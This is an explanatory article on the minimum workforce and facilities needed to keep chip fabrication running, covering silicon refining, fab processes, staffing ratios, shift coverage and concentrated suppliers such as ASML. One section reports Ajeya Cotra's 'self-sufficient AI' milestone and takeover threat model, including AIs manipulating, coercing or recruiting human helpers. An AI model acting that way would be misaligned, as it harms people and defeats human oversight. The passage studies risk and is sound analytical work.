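# How many humans and facilities are needed to keep chip fabrication running

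## What it takes to make a chip, and what "minimum" can mean

A computer chip is a small piece of silicon that carries transistors, which are tiny electrical switches, and the wiring that joins them. The largest chips hold many billions of transistors. Factories called fabs make chips on wafers, thin discs of very pure silicon up to 300 mm across. Other companies supply almost everything a fab uses. They build its machines, purify its gases, grow its silicon and generate its power, and they rely in turn on mines, hauliers, schools and farms.

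Governments that worry about earthquakes, wars and epidemics have a practical reason to ask how few people and sites could keep chips coming. The question now matters for artificial intelligence too, because AI systems run on chips and people still make them. The answer depends heavily on what "minimum" means, and following one chip through its manufacture makes this easier to see. Blackwell, an AI processor from the American chip designer NVIDIA, is a good example because Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest contract chipmaker, fabricates it, and NVIDIA has publicly described much of the route.

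### From quartz to wafer

The raw material is quartz, a common mineral made of silicon and oxygen. Smelters heat it with carbon in an electric arc furnace, and the carbon removes the oxygen. The crucible of a medium-sized furnace is about seven metres across. The product is metallurgical silicon, which the German producer Wacker says is 98 to 99 percent pure. That is pure enough for aluminium alloys but not for transistors, because stray atoms change how silicon conducts electricity.

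Chemical plants therefore react the solid with hydrogen chloride to make trichlorosilane, a liquid that boils at 31.8 °C and can be purified by distillation, as Kiel University's *Materials and Processes for Silicon Technology* describes. In the Siemens process, they then pass the vapour over hot silicon rods in a closed vessel, where pure silicon deposits on the rods. The product, polysilicon, has fewer than 10¹⁴ foreign atoms per cubic centimetre, according to MicroChemicals' *From Quartz Sand to High-Purity Silicon*. A cubic centimetre of silicon holds about 5 × 10²² atoms, so at most about two atoms in a billion are foreign. Solar panel makers accept much less pure silicon than chipmakers do, according to Wacker's *Annual Report 2022*, so a plant that supplies solar factories cannot necessarily supply a fab.

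Polysilicon consists of many small crystals, and the boundaries between them disturb the current. In the Czochralski process, crystal growers melt it in a crucible of very pure quartz, add a trace of an element such as boron or phosphorus to set its conductivity, and dip in a thin seed crystal. They pull the seed slowly upwards while it rotates, and the melt freezes onto it as one continuous crystal. The wafer maker Siltronic attributes the crystal's quality to precise control of temperature, flow, rotation and pulling speed. Grinding machines then trim the ingot to a cylinder, saws cut it into discs, and other machines round the edges of each disc, then flatten, polish and clean it.

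### Inside the fab

A fab builds up a chip layer by layer, and most layers go through the same loop. A deposition tool coats the wafer with a thin film, such as metal or insulator. Another machine spreads a light-sensitive resist on top. The lithography tool projects a circuit pattern onto the resist from a mask, a kind of stencil specific to one chip design. A developer then washes away part of the resist, leaving the pattern. Etching removes the film wherever the resist no longer covers it. Cleaning tools strip off the remaining resist and debris, and the loop starts again. Between loops, other tools implant atoms, polish the surface flat or measure the result.

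A full manufacturing process takes hundreds or thousands of steps, according to the electrical engineers Wong and Plummer in *Implications of Technology Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*. TechRadar's *The future of leading-edge chips according to TSMC* reported that TSMC's 5 nm process uses 81 masks, which implies some 81 passes through lithography. More than ten layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are made on a 4 nm process, according to The Week's *Nvidia ushers in new era of AI with Grace Blackwell chips* (2025), and TSMC derived its 4 nm processes from the 5 nm one. A wafer typically takes around three months to go through the whole process. Small losses compound over so many steps. If each of 1,000 steps spoiled one chip in a thousand, only about 37 percent of the chips would survive to the end.

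Names such as "5 nm" refer to process nodes, or generations of chipmaking technology. The number once gave a length on the chip, but Wong and Plummer now regard the names mainly as marketing. They rate Intel's 10 nm as roughly equal to TSMC's 7 nm. "Leading-edge" means the newest nodes. "Mature" often means 28 or 40 nm and above, and mature chips still run cars, cameras and power supplies. TSMC offers nodes from 130 nm to 2 nm at its six largest sites.

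All of this happens in a cleanroom, where fans push air through fine filters around the clock because a single speck of dust can ruin a chip. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2024), the American trade body, describes modern tools as enclosed systems that physically separate workers from the process, so people in a cleanroom mostly tend machines and seldom touch a wafer. An economically viable logic fab needs about 300,000 square feet (28,000 square metres) of cleanroom, and a typical memory fab needs twice that, according to *Micron Semiconductor Manufacturing Project, Clay, NY, Draft Environmental Impact Statement*, the US standards agency NIST's review of a project by the American memory maker Micron. The minimum for a logic fab is economic, and a much smaller cleanroom can still make chips at a higher cost per chip.

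The cleanroom is only one part of the site. For one Micron fab, NIST's *Draft Environmental Assessment for Micron ID1, Boise, Idaho* lists a central utility plant, an electrical substation, water and wastewater treatment, and separate buildings for probing wafers and supporting production. Tools rinse wafers repeatedly, and tap water would leave salts and particles behind, so the water plant makes ultrapure water by removing nearly everything dissolved or suspended in it. Micron's planned four-fab complex at Clay, New York, would draw 48 million gallons of water a day (about 180 million litres) for all its uses, more than the whole city of Syracuse uses, according to Manufacturing Today's *Micron $100B New York megafab faces growing local environmental pushback* (2026).

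Fabs run day and night, chiefly because they are so expensive. Wong and Plummer put the cost of a new one at about $20 billion. Spread over five years, that is roughly $11 million a day, whether or not the fab processes any wafers. Furnaces, vacuum chambers and lasers also behave most predictably when they never stop, and after a halt engineers have to recheck each tool before using it on wafers. Because a week has 168 hours, keeping one post filled around the clock takes at least four people working 40-hour weeks, and closer to five with holidays and illness.

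### From wafer to data centre

The transcript *NVIDIA at COMPUTEX 2025* (2025) describes the remaining steps, which NVIDIA showed in a film at a Taipei trade fair. Testers find the good chips, and machines cut them from the wafer. For packaging, TSMC and two other companies mount 32 Blackwell chips and 128 stacks of memory on a second wafer that holds only wiring. This makes 16 processors, each with two chips and eight memory stacks. Another company, KYEC, then runs each processor for several hours in an oven at 125 °C to expose weak ones. At the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, robots place more than 10,000 components on each circuit board, and technicians assemble boards, cooling and cables into a rack that has 1.2 million components and weighs 1,800 kg.

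For Vera Rubin, Blackwell's successor, NVIDIA counts hundreds of suppliers in more than 350 factories across 30 countries. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the company's March conference that installing a Vera Rubin system takes two hours, compared with two days for its predecessor (NVIDIA, 2026, transcript). Faster installation at the end of the supply chain doesn't reduce the work done with furnaces and crystal pullers at its start.

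### Four things to settle before counting

The minimum crew is the fewest people who can maintain a given output for a given time. Today's payroll also covers sales, new products and growth. Any estimate of the minimum must first specify which chips are made, how many, for how long, and whether worn-out machines need replacing.

The machines a fab needs depend on the chips it makes. A fab that makes 40 nm chips for cars doesn't need EUV lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML supplies. Making Blackwell chips does require them, and those chips can't work without memory, which comes from different fabs. A complete electronic system may also need analog and power chips, as Wong and Plummer point out. Maintaining the supply of AI hardware therefore means keeping several kinds of fab running at once.

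Staffing should fall more slowly than output, because even a tiny fab needs at least one of every kind of tool and somebody who can repair it. TSMC sorts its 300 mm fabs by monthly capacity into sizes of about 10,000 wafers, about 25,000 and more than 100,000, and rates operating cost as high for the smallest and low for the largest. At full capacity, a fab of the smallest size would make about 120,000 wafers a year, less than 1 percent of the 17 million that TSMC gives for its total annual capacity. People would disagree about whether that counts as keeping chip production going or as collapse.

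The minimum also depends on how long the fab must run. Stocks of gases, chemicals and spare parts give a fab a runway, a period in which it can keep running after a supplier stops, so a short trial overstates what a small crew can sustain. Over years, people leave, and newcomers have to pick up tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers gain from practice and nobody has fully written down. Wong and Plummer say that the development of manufacturing processes depends on it. Deb Shoquist, NVIDIA's head of operations, says much the same of the people who run her suppliers' production floors, who "really know the problems of manufacturing". Her remark comes from NVIDIA's *How the World’s Most Advanced AI Infrastructure Supply Chain Invents the Future* (2026), a company blog post praising its partners, so it is weak evidence for how long a replacement would need to learn the job.

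The count probably depends most on whether it includes replacing worn-out machines. Technicians can keep a failing machine running for a while with repairs or parts taken from other machines, but eventually someone has to build a new one. The count then includes the toolmaker, the firms that make its lenses, lasers and pumps, and the firms that supply those, with no obvious place to stop.

Four cases cover most of what people have in mind when they ask for a minimum.

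| Case | What has to continue | Worn-out machines | Who belongs in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run an existing fab for weeks | Output of one fab, largely from stocks | Patch them or do without | The crew on site, with power and water still arriving |
| Run it for years | Steady output of one fab | Repair them with new parts and replace some | The crew, its successors, and suppliers of materials, parts and tools |
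| Sustain the whole industry indefinitely | A chosen output of every necessary kind of chip | Replace all of them, including the machines that make machines | Everyone in the chain, and everyone who supports them |
| Expand it | Rising output | Replace them and add more | All of the above, plus builders and extra toolmakers |

The first two cases assume a working world outside the fab. The third removes that assumption, so a fab's staff list becomes a poor guide to the total number of people needed.

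Expanding chip production is slow even with the support of the whole world economy. The first fab at Clay will open in 2030 and the others in phases through 2041, according to Construction Dive. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* puts TSMC's spending on new capacity at nearly $240 billion over ten years. Suppliers have to expand alongside the fabs, and *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes billions of dollars from NVIDIA for more packaging, testing and other capacity through 2028. Permits, finance and expected demand affect all these schedules, so the schedules can't be used to work out how many workers are needed.

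### Three groups of people

Counts of chip workers can differ simply because they include different groups. The narrowest count covers the people on site: operators, technicians and engineers in the fab and its utility plants, including those whom equipment makers pay to maintain their tools there. A broader count adds upstream labour, which is the work done elsewhere to supply the fab, such as building lithography machines, mining quartz and running power stations. The broadest count also includes the people who feed, house and train all these workers.

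Planners make a similar split. WRVO's *Micron completing environmental impact statement for Clay megafab* (2023) reports that Graham Trelstad, a consultant on the environmental review for Clay, distinguished Micron's own employees from the "indirect or induced growth" in homes and businesses around them. A regional review like this will miss most upstream labour, such as the work at a lens factory in Germany, because that labour doesn't affect local conditions such as traffic in central New York.

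The supporting group is the hardest to measure. Some of its members can be identified, such as the people who teach apprentices. NIST records a commitment by Micron to hire up to 20 apprentices a year in both New York and Idaho, working with local industry associations and a college. But a baker in Syracuse feeds fab technicians along with everyone else, and only a small part of the baker's work supports chipmaking. A count of the people needed to run fabs for a few weeks can leave out bakers and teachers and assume they keep working, but a count for an industry that has to last indefinitely must include them, because a workforce that nobody trains or replaces is gone within a working lifetime.

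### Where the AI question comes from

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed a milestone to replace arguments about whether "artificial general intelligence" had arrived. Her post, *Self-sufficient AI*, defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems plus the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and robots to build and maintain that industry. To qualify, the AIs must be able to "keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" if every human suddenly died. At first they might fit more copies onto existing hardware by making their software more efficient. Eventually they would have to mine quartz, make wafers and chips, and build power stations. Of the four cases, this is expansion, with no human workers.

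Cotra chose the milestone because she studies whether AI systems could take over the world. AIs that killed everyone before reaching self-sufficiency "would be taking themselves down with us". She does not treat that as a guarantee of safety, because AI systems might seize control while still relying on people for physical work, or might manipulate or coerce people into building what they lack. Meeting the definition depends on what companies have built as well as on what AI can do. A very capable system with too few robots in the power stations would not meet it, at least at first.

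In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra set a lower bar, which she calls adequacy. A sector reaches it once removing all the humans would cut output by less than 100 percent, even if the machines could produce very little. She applies this to "AI production", meaning the whole stack of chips, fabs, equipment makers and power plants. The minimum again depends on the output required, which could be anything from barely producing to growing indefinitely.

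In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra asks for a detailed map of the AI production stack, showing how many people, machines and power plants it takes to keep millions of AIs running. She also wants to know how many people the stack could lose today without affecting those AIs, and to track that number each year. She guesses that the AIs need tens of millions of people now, but thinks full self-sufficiency within ten years is more likely than not. The number matters to her because AIs attempting a takeover could coerce or recruit a few hundred or a few thousand human helpers, but would struggle to get a million.

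Such a map faces two difficulties. First, Clara Collier, who moderated the conversation, doubted that anyone could separate the chips and energy that serve AI from the rest of the economy, which is the baker's problem on a larger scale. Second, a total doesn't show who the people are or where they live. Lee gives the example of a mine in Chile, where someone has to be on site to do the part of the job that robots cannot. A million survivors chosen at random would include very few people who can repair an EUV machine, and most of those few would be on a different continent from where they were needed.

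## How many people work in a fab

On-site staff are the easiest of the three groups to count, because chipmakers publish headcounts and governments record the jobs that companies promise in return for subsidies. A headcount means little without the fab's output, so the useful ratio is people per 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity (the number of wafers a fab can start in a month).

### Headcounts and wafers

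At the end of 2025, TSMC had 90,557 permanent employees. It has capacity for 17 million wafers a year, or about 1.4 million a month, with smaller wafers converted into their 300 mm equivalent. That is 64 employees per 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity. The ratio is 72 if calculated from the 15 million wafers TSMC shipped.

This average covers plants of very different ages. In Taiwan alone, TSMC runs four large sites for 300 mm wafers and five older-format fabs, four for 200 mm wafers and one for 150 mm wafers. About 78,200 of its people work in Taiwan, and the four large sites can process just over 13 million wafers a year. If all those people worked at the four sites, there would be 72 people for every 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity. The true figure must be lower, because the 78,200 also staff the five older-format fabs, the headquarters and the research centres.

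One of the four, Fab 18, makes some of TSMC's most advanced chips. When it began producing 3 nm chips, TSMC put the site's direct jobs at over 11,300. The site has eight buildings, each with about twice the cleanroom area of a standard logic fab. Fab 18 is in TSMC's largest class of fab, which has a capacity of at least 100,000 wafers a month, so it should need at most about 113 people per 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity. If it had a quarter of the four sites' combined capacity, it would need 42.

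The company's new site in Arizona looks much more labour-intensive. Its first fab has been in volume production since late 2024, and Axios' *TSMC is booming in Phoenix* (2025) put its workforce at 3,000. By 2026 the site employed more than 3,500 people, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*, still with one fab in volume production. The market-research firm Industrial Info estimates the fab's output at 10,000 to 30,000 wafers a month, which gives a ratio of 117 to 350 employees per 1,000 monthly wafers. This ratio overstates the staff needed to run one fab steadily, because some of those employees were probably preparing the second fab, due to start volume production in 2027, and a new site has start-up problems that an established one doesn't.

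Planned staffing for the finished site looks more like Taiwan's. TSMC (2022), the company's announcement of a second Arizona fab, projected that the two fabs together would make over 600,000 wafers a year with 4,500 direct employees, or 90 per 1,000 monthly wafers. NIST's *TSMC Arizona*, the US government's award document, lists about 6,000 manufacturing jobs for three fabs. Rose Castanares, the site's president, expects 12,000 jobs for six fabs, according to Taiwan News. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to build 30% of its 2nm and more advanced chips* gives the eventual goal as at least 100,000 wafer starts a month, so the ratio would be 120 jobs or fewer per 1,000 monthly wafers. These forecasts all come to between 2,000 and 2,250 jobs per fab, which suggests that the company is multiplying by a rule of thumb and has not yet worked out its staffing post by post.

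TSMC and its partners are building a fab in Dresden, Germany, for older 28/22 nm and 16/12 nm processes, none of which needs EUV lithography. TSMC's *ESMC Breaks Ground on Dresden Fab* gives a planned capacity of 40,000 wafers a month and about 2,000 direct jobs, or 50 jobs per 1,000 wafers a month. The low ratio makes sense because a wafer on an older process goes through fewer steps and so takes less work. But 2,000 is also the usual round number for one fab, so the ratio may be low partly because this fab is planned to make more wafers.

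In May 2024, the consultancy McKinsey estimated that a leading-edge fab with a capacity of 20,000 to 45,000 wafers a month employs 1,100 to 1,350 engineers and 950 to 1,200 technicians.

| Site | People | Wafers a month | People per 1,000 monthly wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, all sites, 2025 | 90,557 | About 1.4 million | 64 |
| TSMC in Taiwan, 2025 | 78,207 | Over 1.08 million | At most 72 |
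| Fab 18, Taiwan, as announced | Over 11,300 | Over 100,000 | About 113 or less |
| Arizona, one fab in production, 2026 | Over 3,500 | 10,000–30,000 | 117–350 |
| Arizona, two-fab plan, 2022 | 4,500 | 50,000 | 90 |
| Arizona, six-fab plan | 12,000 | At least 100,000 | At most 120 |
| Dresden, plan | About 2,000 | 40,000 | 50 |
| McKinsey's typical leading-edge fab | 2,050–2,550 | 20,000–45,000 | 57–103 |

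McKinsey's ranges also give a rough idea of how staffing changes with fab size. If the low headcount belongs to the smaller fab and the high one to the larger, 25,000 more wafers a month take only 500 more people, or 20 per extra 1,000 wafers. At that rate, a fab would need about 1,650 people at almost any output, and one making 10,000 wafers a month would need about 1,850 in total. This estimate rests on only two points, and the relationship may not be linear below 20,000 wafers. Still, it fits the expectation that a small fab needs nearly as many kinds of specialist as a large one. If it holds, multiplying 64 people per 1,000 wafers by a very small output would greatly underestimate the staff needed.

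### Builders, researchers and office staff

Some of the largest job numbers reported for fabs count construction workers, who leave before production settles down. NIST's award document lists over 20,000 construction jobs in Arizona alongside the 6,000 permanent ones, but the 20,000 is a cumulative total, so there may never have been 20,000 people on site at once. For Fab 18, TSMC counted 23,500 construction jobs, about twice the permanent number. McKinsey's rule is about 100 construction workers for every $1 billion of spending, which would mean 2,000 for a $20 billion fab. Construction workers count toward the workforce an industry needs only when it has to replace its fabs or add new ones.

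Researchers are harder to separate from the permanent staff. TSMC planned to put 8,000 of them in one research centre in Hsinchu, Taiwan. An industry that stopped developing new nodes could do without most of their work, but researchers also help solve production problems.

Head office accounts for only a small share of TSMC's workforce. Women hold 27,649 of the company's technical posts, or 32.2 percent, which implies about 85,900 technical posts in all. The definition of a technical post is broad, covering research, operations, quality control and information technology, and only about 5 percent of permanent employees fall outside it. Leaving out both that 5 percent and the 8,000 researchers lowers TSMC's ratio from 64 people per 1,000 monthly wafers to about 55. Most employees therefore have some connection with making chips, even if many could be absent for a month without stopping production.

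### The main jobs

Equipment technicians install, calibrate and repair the tools. They replace worn parts, clean chambers and check that a machine gives the right result before it processes wafers again. Equipment engineers look after the same machines over a longer period, finding out why a tool keeps failing and planning upgrades. Operators tend the production line, load or move wafers where machines don't, and respond to alarms. In newer fabs, overhead transport systems carry most of the wafers, so operators there have less to do than they once did.

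Process engineers are responsible for the recipe of a step (settings such as temperature, gas flow and time), and they watch for drift and correct it. Integration engineers make sure the steps work together, because a change that improves an etch may spoil the film the next tool lays down. Yield engineers trace failed chips back to the step or contamination that damaged them. Facilities staff run the water, power, air, gas and chemical systems. Others schedule production, test materials in laboratories or supervise shifts.

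The published shares are coarse, and they depend on how each source draws its categories.

| Source | Engineers and similar | Technicians and similar | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, all staff, end of 2025 | 49% "professionals" | 28% technicians | 13% assistant engineers and clerical staff, 11% managers |
| McKinsey, typical leading-edge fab | About 53% | About 47% | Not counted |

US fabs appear to employ fewer engineers. *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (Karsten and Koslosky, 2026) collects figures from a trade body and a government survey, in which scientists and engineers make up 39 percent of the American fabrication workforce and technicians hold nearly half of foundry jobs. None of these counts separates process, yield and equipment engineers, or shows how many of the technicians are operators.

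How much each job matters depends on how long the fab has to run. Over a few weeks, with settled recipes and an unchanging product, a fab could probably manage without most of its yield and integration engineers. It would need its equipment technicians and facilities staff within days, because pumps fail and problems at the water plant need prompt attention. Over several years the engineers become necessary again, because tools age, suppliers change their chemicals, and each small change makes the old recipes work slightly less well.

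### The skills employers look for

To find out what skills fab employers want, Karsten and Koslosky of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) searched Lightcast, a commercial database of job advertisements. They started with advertisements from companies that run fabs in the United States, kept those for production-related occupations, and searched them for words tied to chipmaking steps, such as "etching" and "photolithography". They used a language model to remove the often long descriptions of the employer, which would have produced false matches. This left 3,441 advertisements from 31 employers, posted between January 2023 and April 2025.

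The postings covered 85 occupations. Engineers were the largest group, followed by technicians and software developers. Critical thinking, communication and leadership were among the most common requirements, but employers ask for those almost everywhere. To find the skills distinctive to fabs, CSET calculated each skill's location quotient, which is the share of fab postings that mention the skill divided by the share of all US postings that mention it. A value of 1 means fabs ask for the skill as often as other employers do. The location quotient was 562 for electronics manufacturing skills and 429 for micro manufacturing skills.

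Those values are extreme. Even if every fab posting asked for electronics manufacturing, a quotient of 562 would mean that only about one in 562 US postings did. The values are partly a result of the method, because a search for words like "microelectronics" will find postings that ask for microelectronics skills. The sample also leans towards Intel, which posted the most jobs, and contains few postings from TSMC or Samsung. Because it counts job postings rather than workers, jobs with high turnover make up more of the sample than of the workforce.

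Training times are a better guide to how easily a fab could replace someone. Engineers new to the industry typically need one to two years of extra specialised training, according to a US government survey that Karsten and Koslosky cite. Training for technicians varies widely, from a ten-day course in Arizona on cleanroom rules, safety and basic tools to an 18-month maintenance apprenticeship at the chipmaker GlobalFoundries. Companies also recruit from drug factories, power stations and military maintenance crews, where people already know how to follow strict procedures or repair heavy machines. A fab that lost its operators could probably find and train others within weeks, but replacing its experienced engineers would take much longer.

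### Filling a post around the clock

Some posts in a fab, such as watching the gas system or repairing etching tools, need someone on duty at every hour. Covering the week's 168 hours takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. If holidays, illness and training leave each person working 44 weeks of the year, their average week falls to about 34 hours, and each post needs about five people. A fab with 200 such posts therefore needs about 1,000 people, compared with 840 if no one were ever absent.

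Only a fraction of a fab's employees are at work at any moment. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five people, so if all the technicians in McKinsey's typical fab work shifts, its 950 to 1,200 technicians fill only 190 to 240 posts. At the same ratio, TSMC's 24,917 technicians would fill about 5,000 posts across the whole company, or between three and four for every 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity. Engineers who work office hours fill one post each and are away at night and on weekends, so a fab that employs 2,000 people may have only a few hundred on site at three o'clock on a Sunday morning.

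The number of people a fab needs depends heavily on their working hours. With 60-hour weeks and no leave, each post needs 2.8 people, so 200 posts need 560. With 12-hour shifts every day of the week, two people can cover a post and 400 can run the fab. Few people could keep that up for long, and tired technicians make expensive mistakes. But in an emergency lasting a few weeks, a crew less than half the normal size could fill every post. Automation and remote work can also reduce the number of posts.

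### McKinsey's 107,000 workers

Another McKinsey article, *Reimagining labor to close the expanding US semiconductor talent gap* (Wiseman, Jay and colleagues, 2024), estimated that new US fabs announced for 2020 to 2029 would need about 107,000 full-time workers. Those fabs would add capacity for 2.9 million wafers a year, or about 242,000 a month. That is about 443 people per 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity, seven times TSMC's company-wide figure.

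McKinsey's consultants took past headcounts from chip companies, sorted by wafer size and role, and worked out how many people the companies employed per unit of capacity. They multiplied this ratio by the capacity of the announced fabs, which they took from a database run by SEMI, a trade association. Then they divided the total among engineering and technical roles, also using company employment plans and expert opinion. Finally, they added the workers needed to replace people who leave existing and new fabs. This raises the requirement to about 190,000 workers for the decade, including about 164,000 between 2024 and 2029.

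Going by McKinsey's own typical fab, producing 242,000 wafers a month would take between five and six fabs at the top of its size range, or about 12 at the bottom. Together they would employ between 14,000 and 25,000 people, so the 107,000 figure is four to eight times too high to be their operating staff.

Several things could explain the gap. The headcounts behind the 107,000 cover different phases of fab construction, and the estimate is for the labour needed "to build and staff" the new plants, so it probably includes engineers and technicians who install and tune tools. McKinsey counts building trades such as welders and electricians separately. Company headcounts may also include researchers, and older fabs with smaller wafers need more people for the same area of silicon. The benchmarks are McKinsey's internal data, so outsiders cannot tell how much each cause contributes. Three months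 earlier, McKinsey had expected the wave of US investment to create up to 48,000 jobs at fabs, less than half as many. The plant figures are a much better estimate of how many people keep a finished fab running, though the 107,000 is useful to a college deciding how many technicians to train.

### Why a payroll is not a minimum crew

All these figures reflect how many people companies found it profitable to employ, or expected to. For a fab, that number can be well above the minimum needed to keep it running, because labour is cheap compared with lost output. TSMC spent NT$396 billion on pay and benefits in 2025, about a tenth of its revenue. One percent more revenue would have covered the cost of nearly 9,000 average employees. When a slightly better yield is worth that much, it makes sense to keep hiring yield engineers even after the fab has enough people to keep producing chips.

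Making many different products also requires more staff. In 2025 TSMC made 12,682 products for 534 customers, using 305 different process technologies. Staff have to set up each new product and give customers reports and help. A fab that made one chip on one unchanging process would avoid most of this work, but there is no commercial example from which to measure the saving.

Fabs can run with some jobs unfilled. Karsten and Koslosky cite estimates that in 2022, 5 percent of US semiconductor engineering jobs were vacant and the manufacturing side of the industry was short of about 13,000 workers. American fabs kept making chips, so the minimum number of workers needed is below full staffing, though these figures don't show how far below.

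Payroll counts can also understate how many people a fab needs, because some of them work for other companies. TSMC uses more than 1,800 guards and other staff from outside the company for the physical side of information security, and equipment makers send their own engineers to look after their tools. TSMC promised 4,500 direct jobs at its first two Arizona fabs and expected another 5,500 high-tech jobs outside the company.

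## The suppliers, sites and labour behind a fab

Most of the work behind a fab happens in other companies' factories, many of them on other continents. A few of those companies have no serious rival, so every leading-edge fab depends on them.

### Counting the sites

Making chips on a wafer takes as many as 300 different inputs, from blank wafers to bulk gases, and more than 50 types of machine (Varas, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2021). These figures are from *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era*, a study by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cites a figure from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) of up to 500 specialised chemicals for some chips.

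If every input and every type of machine came from its own plant, about 350 plants would supply a fab directly. One chemical plant can make several products, so a stripped-down system might need fewer. A few hundred sites is a reasonable guess for this first tier of suppliers.

| Tier | What a leading-edge AI chip needs | What the counts show |
|---|---|---|
| Fabs | A logic fab, a memory fab, and older fabs for power and analog chips | At least three kinds of fab |
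| Packaging and testing | Plants that join processor and memory, then test the result | Three packaging companies and one testing company for Blackwell |
| Equipment | Machines for every step in the fab | More than 50 types |
| Materials | Wafers, gases, resists and other chemicals | Up to 300 inputs, or more on the OECD's count |
| Suppliers' suppliers | Lenses, lasers, pumps, valves and electronics | 5,100 suppliers for ASML alone |
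| Mines and power | Quartz, metals, fuel and electricity | No usable count |

The numbers are much larger at the fifth tier. Varas and colleagues write that an EUV lithography machine has about 100,000 parts from more than 5,000 suppliers, 32 percent of them in the Netherlands, 27 percent in North America and 27 percent in Asia. But ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 gives 5,100 suppliers for the whole company, which also makes simpler lithography machines and measuring tools. An EUV machine alone probably has fewer suppliers, though still likely thousands.

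Mines and power stations are hard to count because they rarely serve chipmaking alone. A copper mine or gas-fired power station may send only a small share of its output towards a fab, yet the fab needs the whole mine or station to be working. A minimum system could share power stations among many factories, but in practice it would need at least two, because stations need maintenance and a sudden power cut ruins wafers.

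An input's cost is a poor guide to how much chip production depends on it. Memory makers etch their chips with a gas called C4F6, and a plant that has tuned its process to C4F6 cannot switch to another gas. Worldwide sales were only about $250 million in 2019, with 88 percent coming from suppliers in Japan, Russia and South Korea. Varas and colleagues estimated that losing any one of those three sources would cost makers of flash memory between $10 billion and $18 billion in revenue, and that replacing the lost capacity would take two to three years. C4F6 plants are therefore as essential as fabs in a count of minimum facilities.

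### Suppliers with few or no rivals

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which adds up the squares of the companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, applied the index to each layer of the AI supply chain. Cloud computing and the use of AI models scored below 1,800. Advanced packaging scored 8,100, about what a market would score if one company held 90 percent of it, and leading-edge lithography scored 10,000.

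ASML has that perfect score, but its EUV machines rely on parts from several specialised companies. A laser from the German firm Trumpf hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, and the vaporised tin emits extreme ultraviolet light. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in the United States, builds the light source around that laser. Mirrors from the German optics company Zeiss direct the light to the wafer. Air absorbs the light, so the process runs in a vacuum maintained by equipment from the British firm Edwards.

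ASML has more than 44,000 full-time equivalent employees at over 60 locations. ASML's *Financial performance* reports that the company sold 327 lithography machines in 2025, 48 of which used EUV. Its staff also design future models and maintain machines already in fabs, so dividing 44,000 by 48 would greatly exaggerate the labour in one EUV machine.

Zeiss's relevant division, Semiconductor Manufacturing Technology (SMT), had 9,349 full-time equivalent employees in September 2025, according to Zeiss. The division also makes equipment for checking and repairing masks. Trumpf reported 16,960 employees in June 2026, but this covers the entire group, including a large business in machine tools for cutting and bending metal. The number who build EUV lasers must be far lower.

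Some suppliers with almost no competition are small. Ajinomoto Fine-Techno, part of the Japanese food group Ajinomoto, makes the insulating film that separates the layers of wiring in the base of a processor's package. According to TrendForce, it reportedly holds more than 95 percent of the world market for the film, which it makes at two sites, with a third due to open in 2032. An undated trade-catalogue profile of the company lists 389 employees, some of whom make adhesives and other chemicals.

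| Company | Product | Employees | What the number covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | EUV machines | Over 44,000 | Whole company, 2025 |
| Zeiss SMT | Optics for ASML's machines | 9,349 | One division, September 2025 |
| Trumpf | Lasers for EUV light | 16,960 | Whole group, June 2026 |
| Ajinomoto Fine-Techno | Packaging film | 389 | Whole company, undated |

The four companies together employ about 71,000 people, fewer than TSMC does, but few of those people could do the work of another company on the list.

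Other materials also come from small groups of companies. Four firms sell more than 90 percent of the polysilicon pure enough for chips, according to Varas and colleagues. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO, both Japanese, are major suppliers of the wafers made from it, and Linde, Air Liquide and Air Products supply much of the high-purity gas. One advantage of this concentration for a minimum system is that fewer companies need to keep running.

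### What it would cost to duplicate the chain

Varas and colleagues also found more than 50 points in the supply chain at which one region held roughly 65 percent or more of the world market. The United States dominated 23 types of equipment, Japan 12 and Europe three, including EUV lithography. About three-quarters of fab capacity was in mainland China, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. For logic chips below 10 nm, Taiwan had 92 percent of capacity and South Korea had the rest.

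These shares date from 2019, and TSMC has since begun volume production in Arizona. The study also counted fabs by location but toolmakers by headquarters, so the American share of the equipment market includes machines that American companies build in Asia.

The study then estimated that giving each major region its own complete supply chain, large enough to meet its 2019 demand, would require $900 billion to $1,225 billion in upfront investment and add $45 billion to $125 billion a year in running costs. Chip prices would rise by 35 to 65 percent. BCG and the association used these estimates to argue against complete self-sufficiency and for about $50 billion in US subsidies, which the association's members stood to receive. In its 2024 update, BCG still valued the savings from global specialisation at roughly $1 trillion.

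The range in the estimated cost of duplicating today's chip industry is more informative than the total, which has little direct bearing on the smallest industry that could work. The low end assumes one local company for each activity, and the high end assumes three. Going from one to three raises the cost of fabs and packaging plants only from $755 billion to $785 billion. The cost of everything else (design, design software, equipment and materials) triples, from $145 billion to $440 billion, even though the three companies would share the same local market. The estimate therefore assumes that the cost of entering these activities hardly depends on how much a company sells. This is a modelling assumption by consultants who know the industry. If it is right, a very small chip industry would save far less on toolmakers than on fabs.

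### An index of vulnerability

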